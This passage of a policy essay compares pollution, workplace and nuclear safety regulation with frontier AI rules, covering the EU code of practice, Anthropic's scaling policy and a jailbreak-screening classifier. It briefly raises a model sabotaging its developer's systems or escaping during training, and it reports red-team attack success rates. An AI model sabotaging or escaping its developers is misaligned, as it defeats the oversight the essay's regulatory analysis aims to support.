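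For a substance that causes cancer, EPA estimates the extra lifetime risk of cancer for the person most exposed to a plant's emissions. If this risk is below one in a million, EPA can leave the limits unchanged. If it is above 100 in a million, EPA generally regards it as unacceptable and has to reduce it without considering cost. Between those levels, EPA weighs further protection against cost and feasibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) records the nickname "fuzzy bright line" for this scheme.

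Environmental groups once argued that a cancer risk of one in a million was itself the limit. They sued after EPA reviewed its emission limits for 238 plants that make or use synthetic organic chemicals and, in 2006, left them unchanged. The groups lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008). The judges held that a risk above one in a million requires EPA to conduct a new rulemaking but doesn't dictate the result. EPA may readopt the old limits if it finds that they already provide an ample margin of safety. Congress had considered and rejected a Senate bill that set a fixed limit for carcinogens. According to data from the industry's trade association, no plant posed a risk above 100 in a million, and two were exactly at that level.

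Some reviews have led to stricter limits, including those for coke ovens in 2005 and solvent cleaning in 2007. But EPA has often had to be forced to carry out these reviews. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy* (2022) found that the agency had completed residual-risk reviews for 101 of the 119 industrial categories that needed one. Another 14 were overdue, half of them by at least five years. EPA had completed reviews for 55 categories since 2015, all but one under a court order or a legal settlement. A further 50 categories of smaller polluters have looser technology limits and never get a risk review.

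A single review can also go out of date. Commercial sterilisers use ethylene oxide gas to treat medical equipment that heat would damage. EPA set technology-based limits for them in 1994, and its 2006 review found the remaining cancer risk acceptable. In 2016 EPA's scientists concluded that the gas was more dangerous than the agency had assumed. EPA then did a second review and issued stricter limits in 2024. EPA (2024) expected the new limits to leave nobody with a lifetime cancer risk above 100 in a million from the emissions, and to cut the number of people facing a risk of at least one in a million by about 92%.

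In July 2025 President Trump gave 41 of the plants two extra years to comply, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026). The statute lets a president do this if the necessary technology is unavailable and an exemption serves national security. So even when EPA sets a limit because existing technology leaves too much risk, a president can delay it partly because the technology to meet it doesn't exist.

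EPA may now withdraw the risk-based limits. In 2024 it accepted that the law requires only one residual-risk review but argued that the law doesn't forbid another, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026). Its March proposal, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), argues that Congress authorised only one review per industry. That is hard to reconcile with EPA's 2006 decision, when commenters asked it to allow for foreseeable changes such as new homes near the plants and it replied that it didn't need to, because it could revisit any rule if there was enough evidence. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EtO NESHAP Reconsideration* (2026) objects that the new reading would make the 2016 findings irrelevant and leave 14 million Americans exposed to elevated cancer risk. EPA planned a final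 decision for winter 2026, according to its *Risk and Technology Review of the National Emissions Standards*.

The agency had used the same legal reasoning in its 2024 rule for petrochemical plants. *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled* (Gardiner, 2026) reports that the administration has exempted scores of plants from that rule too and is rewriting it.

An AI law could use the same two tests but review the risk sooner than eight years, because a model might do its worst damage in its first month. Researchers also keep finding new ways to draw dangerous abilities out of models already in use, so the legislature should state explicitly that the regulator can repeat the risk review whenever the evidence changes. Congress did not settle in 1990 whether reviews could be repeated, and the question is still unresolved for people living near the sterilisers.

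### Water: the river can overrule the technology

American water law applies both tests before a factory gets its permit. The official writing the permit starts with the technology-based limit, then checks whether the discharge could cause the water to fail its quality standard. If it could, the permit must set a stricter limit, even if no available treatment can meet it.

Where a river is already too dirty, the state works out the total load the river can take, sets aside a safety margin and divides the rest among the polluters. The river with thirty factories could take 100 kilograms a day. With a margin of 10 kilograms, each factory would get 3, although even the best-equipped one can only cut its discharge to 4. A new factory generally can't get a permit unless the state has found room for its discharge within the total. This limits the total load even as the number of polluters grows,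 which a BAT rule doesn't do.

The method works only on polluters that need a permit, and most farms don't need one for the fertiliser and manure that rain washes off their fields. In 2022 the Environmental Integrity Project found that about half of the river and stream miles states had assessed were impaired. An AI regulator that divided a total allowable risk among licensed developers would have a similar problem with models people had already downloaded.

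The Supreme Court has restricted how EPA can write the water test into a permit. San Francisco's sewers carry both sewage and rainwater, and in heavy rain they overflow into the Pacific. Besides many specific requirements, the city's permit prohibited any discharge that contributed to a violation of water quality standards. The city complained that it could obey every specific term and still break the law because of the condition of the ocean. In March 2025, the Court ruled five to four in *San Francisco v. EPA* that the Clean Water Act doesn't allow such "end-result" terms. EPA has to work out what a polluter must do to protect the water and put that in the permit.

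The majority noted that when several polluters share the same water, an end-result term doesn't specify how much each must cut. Before 1972 the government had often failed to trace dirty water back to the polluter responsible. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought the statute plainly covered such terms. She warned that an agency without enough information to write precise requirements might now struggle to issue permits at all.

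The ruling interprets one statute and doesn't bind anybody writing AI law, but AI rules face the same problem. New York's original ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk was an end-result term. A developer couldn't have known in advance which safeguards would satisfy it, and if an attacker had used three companies' models, a court would have had to decide which of them created the risk. The alternative is for officials to work out which specific requirements would keep risk to a tolerable level. That is hard for AI because developers know much more about their models than officials do, so Barrett's warning seems more serious for AI than for sewage.

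### Benzene at work: proving the danger first

In American workplaces, the risk test comes first, and failing to satisfy it can prevent regulation. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe, so it required the lowest level that industry could feasibly reach, which is close to a BAT rule.

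The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, by five votes to four. No opinion had a majority, but the leading one, by Justice Stevens, required OSHA to show first that workers faced a significant risk that a stricter limit would reduce. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour significant. OSHA had to support its finding with evidence, but it didn't need scientific certainty and could lean towards caution.

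Once OSHA has shown a significant risk, cost matters much less. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Court held that the agency must protect workers as far as is feasible, without weighing costs against benefits. In 1987, OSHA reissued the benzene limit of 1 part per million, this time with risk estimates. It estimated that exposure over a working lifetime would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers at the old limit and about 10 at the new one.

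The remaining risk was ten times the one Stevens gave as an example of a significant risk, and the work could continue because OSHA thought industry could not feasibly reduce the risk further. Workplace law has a risk test for when to start regulating but none for when an activity has to stop.

An AI regulator under the same law would have to prove a significant risk before it could require any safeguard. OSHA took seven years to restore a limit on a chemical that doctors had linked to leukaemia decades earlier. There would be less evidence about a kind of disaster that has never happened, and the developers would hold most of it.

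### ALARP: when to stop and when to keep going

British safety law, unlike OSHA's, has an upper limit on risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call this standard ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The courts interpret "reasonably practicable" using a 1949 case that a coal miner's widow brought against the National Coal Board. An employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

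The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, divides risks into three zones. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is intolerable, and the activity must change or stop whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and inspectors don't usually press for further reductions. Between those levels, the company has to keep reducing the risk until the next step would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. These figures come from HSE's guidance, not from the Act.

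HSE's figures look like EPA's, but HSE measures risk per year and EPA measures it over a lifetime. A lifetime risk of 100 in a million, spread over 70 years, is about 1.4 in a million a year. So EPA finds a risk unacceptable at roughly the level where British inspectors stop asking for improvements. The comparison is rough because EPA counts cancers and HSE counts deaths. Anyone who borrows a number for AI should check what it measures.

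The middle zone requires a calculation. Suppose a chemical works has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 workers, and a new shut-off system would reduce that to 1 in 100,000. Over 25 years, the system would prevent on average

20 × (1/10,000 − 1/100,000) × 25 = 0.045 deaths

British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the system is worth about £90,000. If it cost £200,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, however, the company has to accept some disproportion between cost and benefit. HSE has set no fixed multiple, but engineers often use figures between two and ten, with higher ones for more serious risks. With a multiple of three, the company must spend up to £270,000, so it would have to buy the system at £200,000 but could refuse at £2 million.

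A company under this duty can't stop reducing risk just because it has matched its best competitor. HSE treats established good practice as the starting point, and the company must then consider what else it could do. ALARP can also require less than a BAT rule, because a technique that a rich competitor can afford may still cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth.

The top, "intolerable" zone would be useful for AI. HSE's guidance is that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site should have a yearly chance below 1 in 5,000. A model that added a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack killing 1,000 people would be well into the intolerable zone by that standard, so there would be no need to discuss the cost of a better filter.

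The middle zone would be much harder to apply, because the required budget depends almost entirely on the assumed death toll. If safeguards reduced that model's risk to 1 in 10,000, halving the remaining risk would save an average of 0.05 lives a year. That is worth £100,000 a year, or £1 million with a multiple of ten. If the attack could kill a million people instead, the same calculation, including the multiple of ten, would justify spending £1 billion a year.

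Limits on individual risk also suit a factory better than a technology that could harm everyone at once. A yearly risk of death of one in a million is broadly acceptable for each neighbour of a chemical works. If everyone in the world faced that risk from the same AI model, an average of 8,000 people would die each year, though the deaths could all come in one disaster after centuries without any.

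### Kalkar: no precaution, no licence

German nuclear law contains the clearest answer to the objection to BAT rules. In the 1970s a consortium was building a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, at Kalkar. A court asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act was definite enough to allow such a reactor. The Act permitted a licence only if the applicant had taken the precautions against damage required by "the state of science and technology".

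The Constitutional Court upheld the Act in August 1978 and compared three phrases that German safety laws use. "Generally recognised rules of technology" are what most practitioners already accept. The "state of technology" is the forefront of technical development, even if most practitioners have not caught up. The "state of science and technology" goes further by requiring whatever precautions scientists judge necessary. If those precautions are not yet technically possible, officials must refuse the licence.

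The court required officials to exclude damage by the standards of "practical reason". Citizens had to accept any uncertainty beyond that, because demanding absolute safety would have ruled out almost every technology. But if the technology needed to meet the standard didn't exist, officials had to refuse the applicant a licence rather than make the neighbours bear the risk.

Builders finished the reactor in 1985, but it never ran because the state government, which had turned against the project, withheld the final permission. The federal government abandoned the project in 1991 after spending about seven billion marks. Politics had more to do with this than the 1978 ruling, but developers will notice that a licence can depend on who wins the next election.

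The German text of the EU's AI Act translates "state of the art" as "the state of technology", the middle phrase. On its own, that phrase requires a company to use the best techniques engineers can offer, but lets it proceed whatever the result. The European code of practice needed a further requirement to forbid release when the best available techniques are inadequate.

### Who decides that the risk is acceptable?

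The code has such a provision. Under recital (a), as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a developer can conclusively rule out a systemic risk by less advanced means. Under Measure 4.2, the developer may not proceed if the risk isn't acceptable. This produces three zones, much as in Britain: less advanced methods are enough where there is clearly no danger, the developer needs the best methods where there may be, and it has to stop if those methods aren't enough.

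In the benzene case, OSHA had to show that a risk was significant before it could demand more. Recital (a) also reverses that burden of proof, because a developer that wants to do less has to show that the risk is absent. This is hard to show by testing. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million failed attempts. The exemption will therefore mostly help developers whose models plainly lack the dangerous ability.

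On paper, the ban on proceeding is as strict as the Kalkar rule, because a developer can't excuse an unacceptable risk by pointing out that nobody has a better safeguard. But at Kalkar, officials had to agree that the reactor was safe enough before the applicant could start it. Under the code, the developer makes that judgement itself and doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. If outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, the developer's framework must describe how.

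A developer deciding whether a risk is acceptable may have a lot of money at stake. Suppose a six-month delay would cost it $500 million. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. If the company cared only about money, the fine would deter it only if it expected at least a one-in-three chance that officials would reject its judgement and impose the maximum. Officials would have to reject that judgement on a question where experts' estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred.

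Companies write their own safety arguments in other dangerous industries too. British nuclear operators, for example, have had to produce safety cases since 1965. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares that tradition with the safety cases that researchers have proposed for frontier AI. Engineers build a traditional case from the start of a design, recording the decisions that made the system safe. The AI versions mostly come after the model is finished, and the argument is that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", a document that only confirms what its writers had already decided.

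In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. It also found that the main contractor had deliberately not told its customer how many hazards it had left unresolved. An AI developer whose last five models caused no disaster could easily assume that the sixth is safe too, and it would also have reasons to keep quiet about unfinished work.

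The Commission can enforce the ban by investigating a model, demanding better safeguards and, if necessary, ordering the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that expects close questioning will be more careful about what it calls acceptable. Still, officials have to act after the company has decided, and a recall does nothing about weights that somebody has already stolen or downloaded. For the few models that reach a developer's highest risk tier, it would be safer to follow the German order and require official agreement before release. Regulators would need enough expert staff to answer in weeks, because long delays would in effect ban these models.

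### The case against stopping alone

Even an honest developer may doubt that it should stop. If it pauses while less careful companies continue, its customers may move to more dangerous models, and the public could end up less safe. Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it dropped its implied promise to pause.

The argument can be right, and a simple model shows when. Suppose the careful developer has 40% of the market and its rivals have 60%. If everyone used the careful developer's model, the yearly risk of a disaster would be 1%, and if everyone used the rivals' models it would be 4%. With the market divided, the risk is

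0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 4% = 2.8%

If the careful developer withdraws its model and all its customers switch, the risk rises to 4%. But some customers may do without, or go back to an older and weaker model. If a fraction m of them switch to the rivals, the risk is

2.4% + 1.6% × m

This is below 2.8% as long as fewer than a quarter switch. In general, a pause makes people safer if the share of customers who switch is smaller than the careful developer's risk divided by its rivals' risk. A company only slightly safer than its rivals, at 3% against 4%, would make people safer by pausing unless more than three-quarters of its customers switched. So the argument against pausing is strong only for a company much safer than the rest, and every company has an incentive to believe it is much safer.

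The calculation also covers only the harm that customers do. If a model might sabotage its developer's systems or escape during training, the risk comes from the developer's own work. Pausing that work removes the risk, and customers don't move it to a competitor by switching.

A careful company may also lose researchers, revenue and influence during a long pause. But if the company is in the lead, a pause directly delays the most dangerous models and may make its rivals feel less rushed. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger.

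Williams and Freund largely accept that the collective problem is real, but they think a pause could lead governments to restrain everyone. Governments would find it hard to ignore a company that gives up revenue because it thinks its own model is too dangerous. Under its current policy, Anthropic can publish a report concluding that risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway, and Williams and Freund doubt that this would cause the same alarm. They were less worried than some critics about losing the promise, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to keep it.

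Anthropic had been widening its exceptions for some time. Its original 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and a later version added the broader footnote about competitors. The present policy instead requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, to approve the report if a decision to go ahead relies partly on how little a model adds to the risk from others. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals. They also point out that a company that believes only collective action can work should be pressing harder for regulation.

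A pause that the law imposes on everyone avoids most of the difficulty. Anthropic no longer makes a general promise to pause, but it has signed the European code and keeps a separate framework for meeting its legal duties. It has therefore agreed in Europe not to proceed with a model whose risk is unacceptable, whatever its competitors do. If the AI Office enforced that rule against all developers, customers in Europe could not switch to a more dangerous product. But the Act applies only to companies that do business in the EU. A developer could still train and sell the same model elsewhere, and an epidemic started with its help could spread to the EU.

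## What the two designs do to innovation

When the best available safeguards leave too much risk, someone has to invent better ones or the model has to stay off the market. A rule's effect on innovation can therefore matter as much as the level of protection it initially requires.

"Innovation" can mean that an existing method spreads, that it gets cheaper, or that somebody invents a better one. Suppose the best filter stops 90% of dangerous requests and costs $10 million a year. Four more developers could install it, its cost could fall to $5 million, or somebody could build a filter that stops 99%. A rule can do well at encouraging one of these effects and badly at encouraging another, and much of the disagreement about regulation and innovation comes from confusing them.

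### What a better method is worth

Suppose a hundred identical factories each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. Cutting the first tonne costs $1, the second $2 and so on, so cutting *a* tonnes costs about a²/2 dollars. The government requires each factory to cut 40 tonnes, which costs each one $800 a year. Then somebody invents a technique that halves the cost of every cut.

Under the fixed limit, a factory that adopts the technique still cuts 40 tonnes and saves $400. Suppose the government had instead charged $40 for every tonne emitted. Before the invention, the factory would also have cut 40 tonnes, because each further tonne would have cost more than $40 to cut. With the new technique it cuts 80 tonnes. Its total bill, including the charge, falls from $3,200 to $2,400, so the technique is worth $800, twice as much as under the limit.

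Tradable permits work like the charge at first. If the government issues 6,000 permits, each for one tonne, they trade at $40 and the first factory to adopt the technique gains about $800. But as more factories adopt it, they need fewer permits and the price falls towards $20. The last factory then saves only about $200 by adopting, less than under the fixed limit. Total emissions stay at 6,000 tonnes as the technique spreads.

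A BAT rule gives other factories a stronger incentive to adopt a new technique than any of the alternatives, but its ratchet effect penalises the factory that invented it. Suppose one factory invents the technique and saves $400 a year until the next review, when the regulator decides that an 80-tonne cut is now the best available. The inventor then spends $1,600, which is $800 more than before the invention. The other factories would have to pay $3,200 to cut 80 tonnes by the old method, so the technique saves each of them $1,600.

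At a discount rate of 10%, the inventor breaks even only if the review comes at least 11.5 years later. In *Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries*, Heyes (1995) modelled a regulator that must update its standards but can choose when, and showed that the regulator can use the delay to influence the supply of new clean technologies.

An outside supplier faces the opposite incentive. Under the 40-tonne limit, it could sell the technique to the hundred factories for at most $40,000 a year in total. Once the regulator tightens the limit, the same technique is worth up to $160,000 a year. So a BAT rule may still produce inventions if independent firms sell equipment and don't have to comply themselves.

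Economists have mostly ranked the designs in a similar order. Milliman and Prince compared five kinds of policy in 1989 and found that direct limits generally gave firms the weakest incentives to innovate, while charges and auctioned permits gave the strongest. Requate surveyed later models in 2005 and also concluded that policies that price pollution mostly do better. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart, 2018) draws on a 1979 article by Magat to argue that BAT rules can spread the current state of the art without encouraging firms to go beyond it. If every competitor bears the same cost, the industry can add it to its prices.

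But the ranking depends on how strict the limit is. If the government had required an 80-tonne cut from the start, the technique would have been worth $1,600 to any factory that invented it, twice as much as under the charge, and no later review would have taken the gain away. This is the argument for technology-forcing. But if nobody invents anything, the factories have to pay $3,200 each or close, unless the government backs down. A factory that expects it to back down has little reason to try to invent something.

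### Cars and the catalytic converter

The best-known test of technology-forcing began in 1970, when Congress told car makers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. No car on sale could meet these limits. Lawmakers based the 90% figure on an estimate of the cuts needed for healthy air, so the law was much closer to a fixed threshold than to a BAT rule. Lee Iacocca, an executive at Ford, claimed that the standards could stop American car production.

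As Vinsel describes in *Establishing the State of the Art*, Congress had allowed EPA to suspend the standards for one year if the car makers couldn't meet them, and EPA held hearings on this between 1972 and 1975. The delays lasted longer than a year. Cars built for 1975 had to meet only intermediate limits, and in 1977 Congress postponed the full cut in hydrocarbons to 1980 and in carbon monoxide to 1981. It also relaxed the final limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

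Even the intermediate limits led most manufacturers to fit catalytic converters, which turn harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones, from 1975. In 1981 they moved to a "three-way" version that also deals with nitrogen oxides. A report for the US Department of Transportation traces the three-way converter to research by car makers and chemical firms in the 1950s. The law gave companies a reason to finish developing this existing idea and put it in every car.

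The companies also tried different methods, since the law prescribed none. Honda and Chrysler met the 1975 limits with redesigned engines, while Ford and General Motors built two different kinds of converter. *Forcing technological change* (Lee, Veloso and colleagues, 2010) found from patents, technical papers and interviews that parts suppliers were an important source of inventions in the 1970s and that car makers gradually took over. That matches the factory example, in which outside suppliers gain most from a tighter limit.

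In *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) counted 2,098 patents on car emission controls that firms applied for between 1970 and 1998. They measured strictness by the estimated cost of the control equipment in each car. Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, when Congress had just passed its two most demanding laws. Between those periods, patenting fell below fifty a year. The effect was larger in the 1970s, when the law was more demanding. This is good evidence that firms respond to strict targets, though the measure of strictness is awkward because the cost of the equipment depends partly on what the firms had invented.

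Patents are also a poor measure of how clean the cars became. In *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues used emissions tests covering nearly every new American car and light truck sold since 1972. Pollution per mile from new vehicles has fallen by more than 99% since the 1960s. To separate the effect of the rules from general progress, they compared vehicles under California's standards with those under federal standards, and also compared vehicle classes, model years and pollutants. They concluded that the standards caused between 50% and 100% of the fall. Carbon dioxide emissions, which these standards don't cover, fell far less.

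This result reflects both better methods and wider use of existing ones, but no method in use in 1970 could have come close to 99%, so invention must account for a good part of it. The study also estimates that starting a later set of standards one year earlier, instead of phasing it in from 2004, would have been worth $20 billion to $30 billion to society.

### When forcing fails

The same car makers faced a second technology-forcing rule at almost the same time. In 1970 the road safety agency required new cars to protect front-seat passengers automatically by July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the two rules. The converter arrived within five years, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly twenty years.

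They argue that the regulatory process explains this, rather than differences in cost and complexity. EPA could grant only a short suspension, so the car makers had to persuade Congress to get more time. The safety agency could postpone its own rule, so lobbying it was worthwhile. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, accept that credibility matters but think this explanation doesn't look at how the technology itself develops. On their view, suppliers and car makers still have to develop the whole system together after a first version of a device is introduced.

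A target can also be too far beyond existing technology. In 1990 California told manufacturers to start selling cars with no exhaust emissions, which Hart calls overreach. The manufacturers could see no way to build such cars at a reasonable price, so they spent a decade lobbying and suing, and the state scaled the rule back. With the converter, several companies already had a promising technique to work on. An AI regulator that wanted to force companies to develop new technology would need to know which safeguards are close to working.

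### Four studies of one machine

Power-station scrubbers are the closest thing to a test of BAT rules. A scrubber sprays the gas from burning coal with a substance such as limestone that absorbs sulphur dioxide. London power stations had them from 1926, but in 1971 only three commercial units were running at American power stations. That year EPA issued limits for new plants based on the best demonstrated technology, though a plant could meet them by burning low-sulphur coal. In 1979 EPA tightened the rule to make new plants remove 70% to 90% of the sulphur dioxide, which in effect required a scrubber. In 1990 Congress switched to tradable permits for both old and new plants.

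Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, found that inventors filed at most four relevant patents a year before 1970 and at least 76 a year afterwards. In a set of 1,237 patents, the timing of new laws and of one seriously expected law explained 64% of the yearly variation. Government research spending explained only 4% of the variation in a larger set. The 64% figure probably overstates the effect of legislation somewhat, because the researchers had to judge how long inventors would keep responding to each law. But the jump after 1970 is too large to depend on that judgment.

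Scrubbers also became cheaper. Taylor and colleagues found in records from 88 power stations that the cost of running scrubbers fell by 17% each time the total electricity generated with them doubled. The cost of building a standard unit that removes 90% of the sulphur dioxide halved over about twenty years. By 1989, before the permits, the best new scrubbers removed 95%.

Bellas (1998), in *Empirical evidence of advances in scrubber technology*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Bellas found no significant progress in the technology in data on the design, performance and cost of scrubbers at American coal plants, although individual scrubbers tended to become cheaper to run as they aged.

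Other plant-level evidence falls between the two. Inventions made before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but did little to increase the share of sulphur dioxide they removed. Inventions made under the permit system increased that share as well. Lange and Bellas (2005), in *Technological Change for Sulfur Dioxide Scrubbers under Market-Based Regulation*, found that scrubbers installed under the permit system were cheaper to buy than older ones, although the price seems to have dropped once instead of declining steadily.

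Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Taylor and colleagues looked at how much the best new scrubbers could remove, while the plant-level studies measured how much power stations' scrubbers actually removed. A station required to remove 90% of its sulphur dioxide gained nothing from removing 95%, even if a manufacturer could supply a scrubber that did so. Under the permit system, removing more meant needing fewer permits. For a station that produced 40,000 tonnes a year before treatment, going from 90% to 95% would save 2,000 permits, worth $300,000 a year at $150 each. Better scrubbers could therefore have existed in the 1980s without improving the average plant's results until the 1990s.

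The studies also counted learning differently. When operators learned how to stop limestone from clogging the pipes, their costs fell without any change in the machine. Taylor and colleagues count this as innovation, and power stations began to hire chemists and train specialist staff for it. A study that measures progress from one generation of machines to the next will miss it. Bellas's finding about ageing scrubbers may reflect the same learning.

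The rules also affected what kinds of technology people invented. After 1979, patents on cleaning coal before burning it fell sharply, because that method removes less than 30% of the sulphur, which was no longer enough to meet the rule. The permit system similarly discouraged invention in cheaper "dry" scrubbers. The expected market for them vanished because many power stations found it cheapest to burn low-sulphur coal and fit a few very effective wet scrubbers. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the record doesn't show permits to be better than the earlier rules at producing inventions.

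Frey (2008) found that even after permits became available, power stations were especially likely to install scrubbers if they faced strict state limits and expected low installation costs. The permits cut the total cost of meeting the national target largely because they let other stations avoid installing scrubbers.

So the BAT rules did better than the theory predicts, at least in making an existing method cheaper. One reason is that the inventing was often done by companies the rules didn't regulate. The number of American firms selling scrubbers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s, and those firms wanted stricter limits because they would create customers. The government also paid for three large prototypes at a power station in Kentucky and ran a regular conference where operators, suppliers and researchers shared what they had learned.

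### Costs that never arrived

If rules make safeguards cheaper, advance estimates of compliance costs should often be too high. In *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, compared predicted and actual costs for several workplace safety rules. In most cases, industry spent less than OSHA had predicted. Complying with the 1974 limit on vinyl chloride cost about a quarter of the estimate. OSHA expected the cotton dust rule to cost about $280 million a year, but it actually cost about $83 million.

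One reason was that officials assumed companies would add ventilation and filters to existing plants, but many changed their processes instead. Textile firms replaced old machines with faster ones that gave off less dust. Some would have done so anyway to keep up with foreign competitors, so the rule did not produce the whole saving. A few workplace rules are also too small a sample to show how often such predictions fail.

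The finding still matters for BAT rules because these rules depend on a judgement about what cost is bearable. In the factory example, a regulator who believes an 80-tonne cut costs $3,200 may reject it, though the factories could make the cut for $1,600 once they had to look for a better way. Hart adds that industry gains bargaining power when people believe a rule will be expensive, so the figures it gives regulators may overstate the cost.

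*Command-and-Control Revisited* (Bergquist, Söderholm and colleagues, 2013) examines Swedish paper mills and metal smelters in the 1970s and 1980s, when Sweden licensed plants one by one under something close to a BAT rule. Officials set emission limits, let companies choose how to meet them, and often allowed several years for trials before fixing the final limits. Emissions fell steeply and companies developed new processes. The study had no comparison group under a different rule, so it shows that BAT permits can leave room for invention, but not that they do so better than the alternatives.

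### A filter that became much cheaper

There is very little evidence of this kind for AI, but there is a short record of one safeguard's costs. In early 2025 Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers, a method that uses separate AI models to screen users' requests and the main model's answers. The company trained these classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In a test with 10,000 artificial attacks, the share that got through fell from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic published a successor in January 2026.

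| | First version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Wrongful refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 0.05% of requests |

For a developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the first version would cost $237 million a year and the second about $10 million. If users send 10 million harmless requests a day, the number wrongly refused would fall from about 38,000 to 5,000. The improvement in refusals is less certain than the saving in computing, because the two refusal figures come from different models and different samples of conversations, and the first was small enough to be due to chance.

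The successor saves computing by checking in two stages. A detector that uses very little computing reads signals inside the main model while it works and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. If a full check adds 50% to the computing an exchange needs, but only 1 exchange in 100 gets one, full checks add 0.5% on average. The successor also checks each answer together with the question, which makes it harder for an attacker to split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. Testers found one serious weakness in 1,700 hours of trying to break it.

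The extra computing the filter needed fell by about 96% in a year, while the cost of building a scrubber took about twenty years to halve. A regulator who judged in 2025 whether the filter was affordable would have relied on a cost that was about to fall sharply. OpenAI's new monitoring may also be about to get much cheaper, though a single example can't show that other safeguards will get cheaper as fast.

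No binding rule forced Anthropic to make the filter cheaper. It probably did so because it pays for the computing itself and wrongful refusals annoy its customers. A power station's owner also wants a cheaper scrubber once a rule requires one, but without the rule the owner would rather not have one at all. Anthropic's case therefore shows that developers can quickly cut the cost of a safeguard they have already decided to run. It doesn't show whether a developer would pay for a safeguard if it expected no benefit, or whether a law would have produced the filter sooner.

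### Did self-set thresholds produce safeguards in time?

Anthropic says its own rule, its scaling policy, was a "forcing function" that made safeguards, including the classifiers it built for ASL-3, requirements for launching a model. It adds that ASL-3 proved feasible at reasonable cost and that some other companies have since built similar filters against biological weapons.

The dates are consistent with this. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and the classifiers in early 2025, and it put ASL-3 into effect that May. The classifiers had been a research project, and they were ready when the company first decided that a model needed them. A company would plausibly assign people to such work early if it had made a public promise and a product launch depended on keeping it.

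But this is a company's account of its own policy, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built without it. A company that feared being blamed for a biological attack would have wanted such a filter anyway. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted similar frameworks within months, which leaves no good comparison group.

Comparing Anthropic's safeguards with one another is more informative. The company built the filters, which required only a small advance on existing methods. Security against the most capable governments required a much larger one, and Anthropic downgraded that requirement to a recommendation before it was due. It had left most of the later safeguards undefined from the start. Thresholds that companies set for themselves seem to have brought forward safeguards that were already within reach, but there is little sign that they can force companies to develop the difficult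 ones.

Car makers could delay the airbag because the agency that wrote the rule could also postpone it. An AI developer that sets its own threshold both writes the rule and has to meet it, so it can postpone it too. Since February 2026 Anthropic has published a list of safety goals and graded its own progress on them. One goal is to develop automated attacks on its systems that outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared". They may keep its staff focused, but missing one has no fixed consequence.

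Promises about research money can fail in the same way. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) says that OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but that the team received only 1% to 2%.

### Where the comparison with pollution breaks

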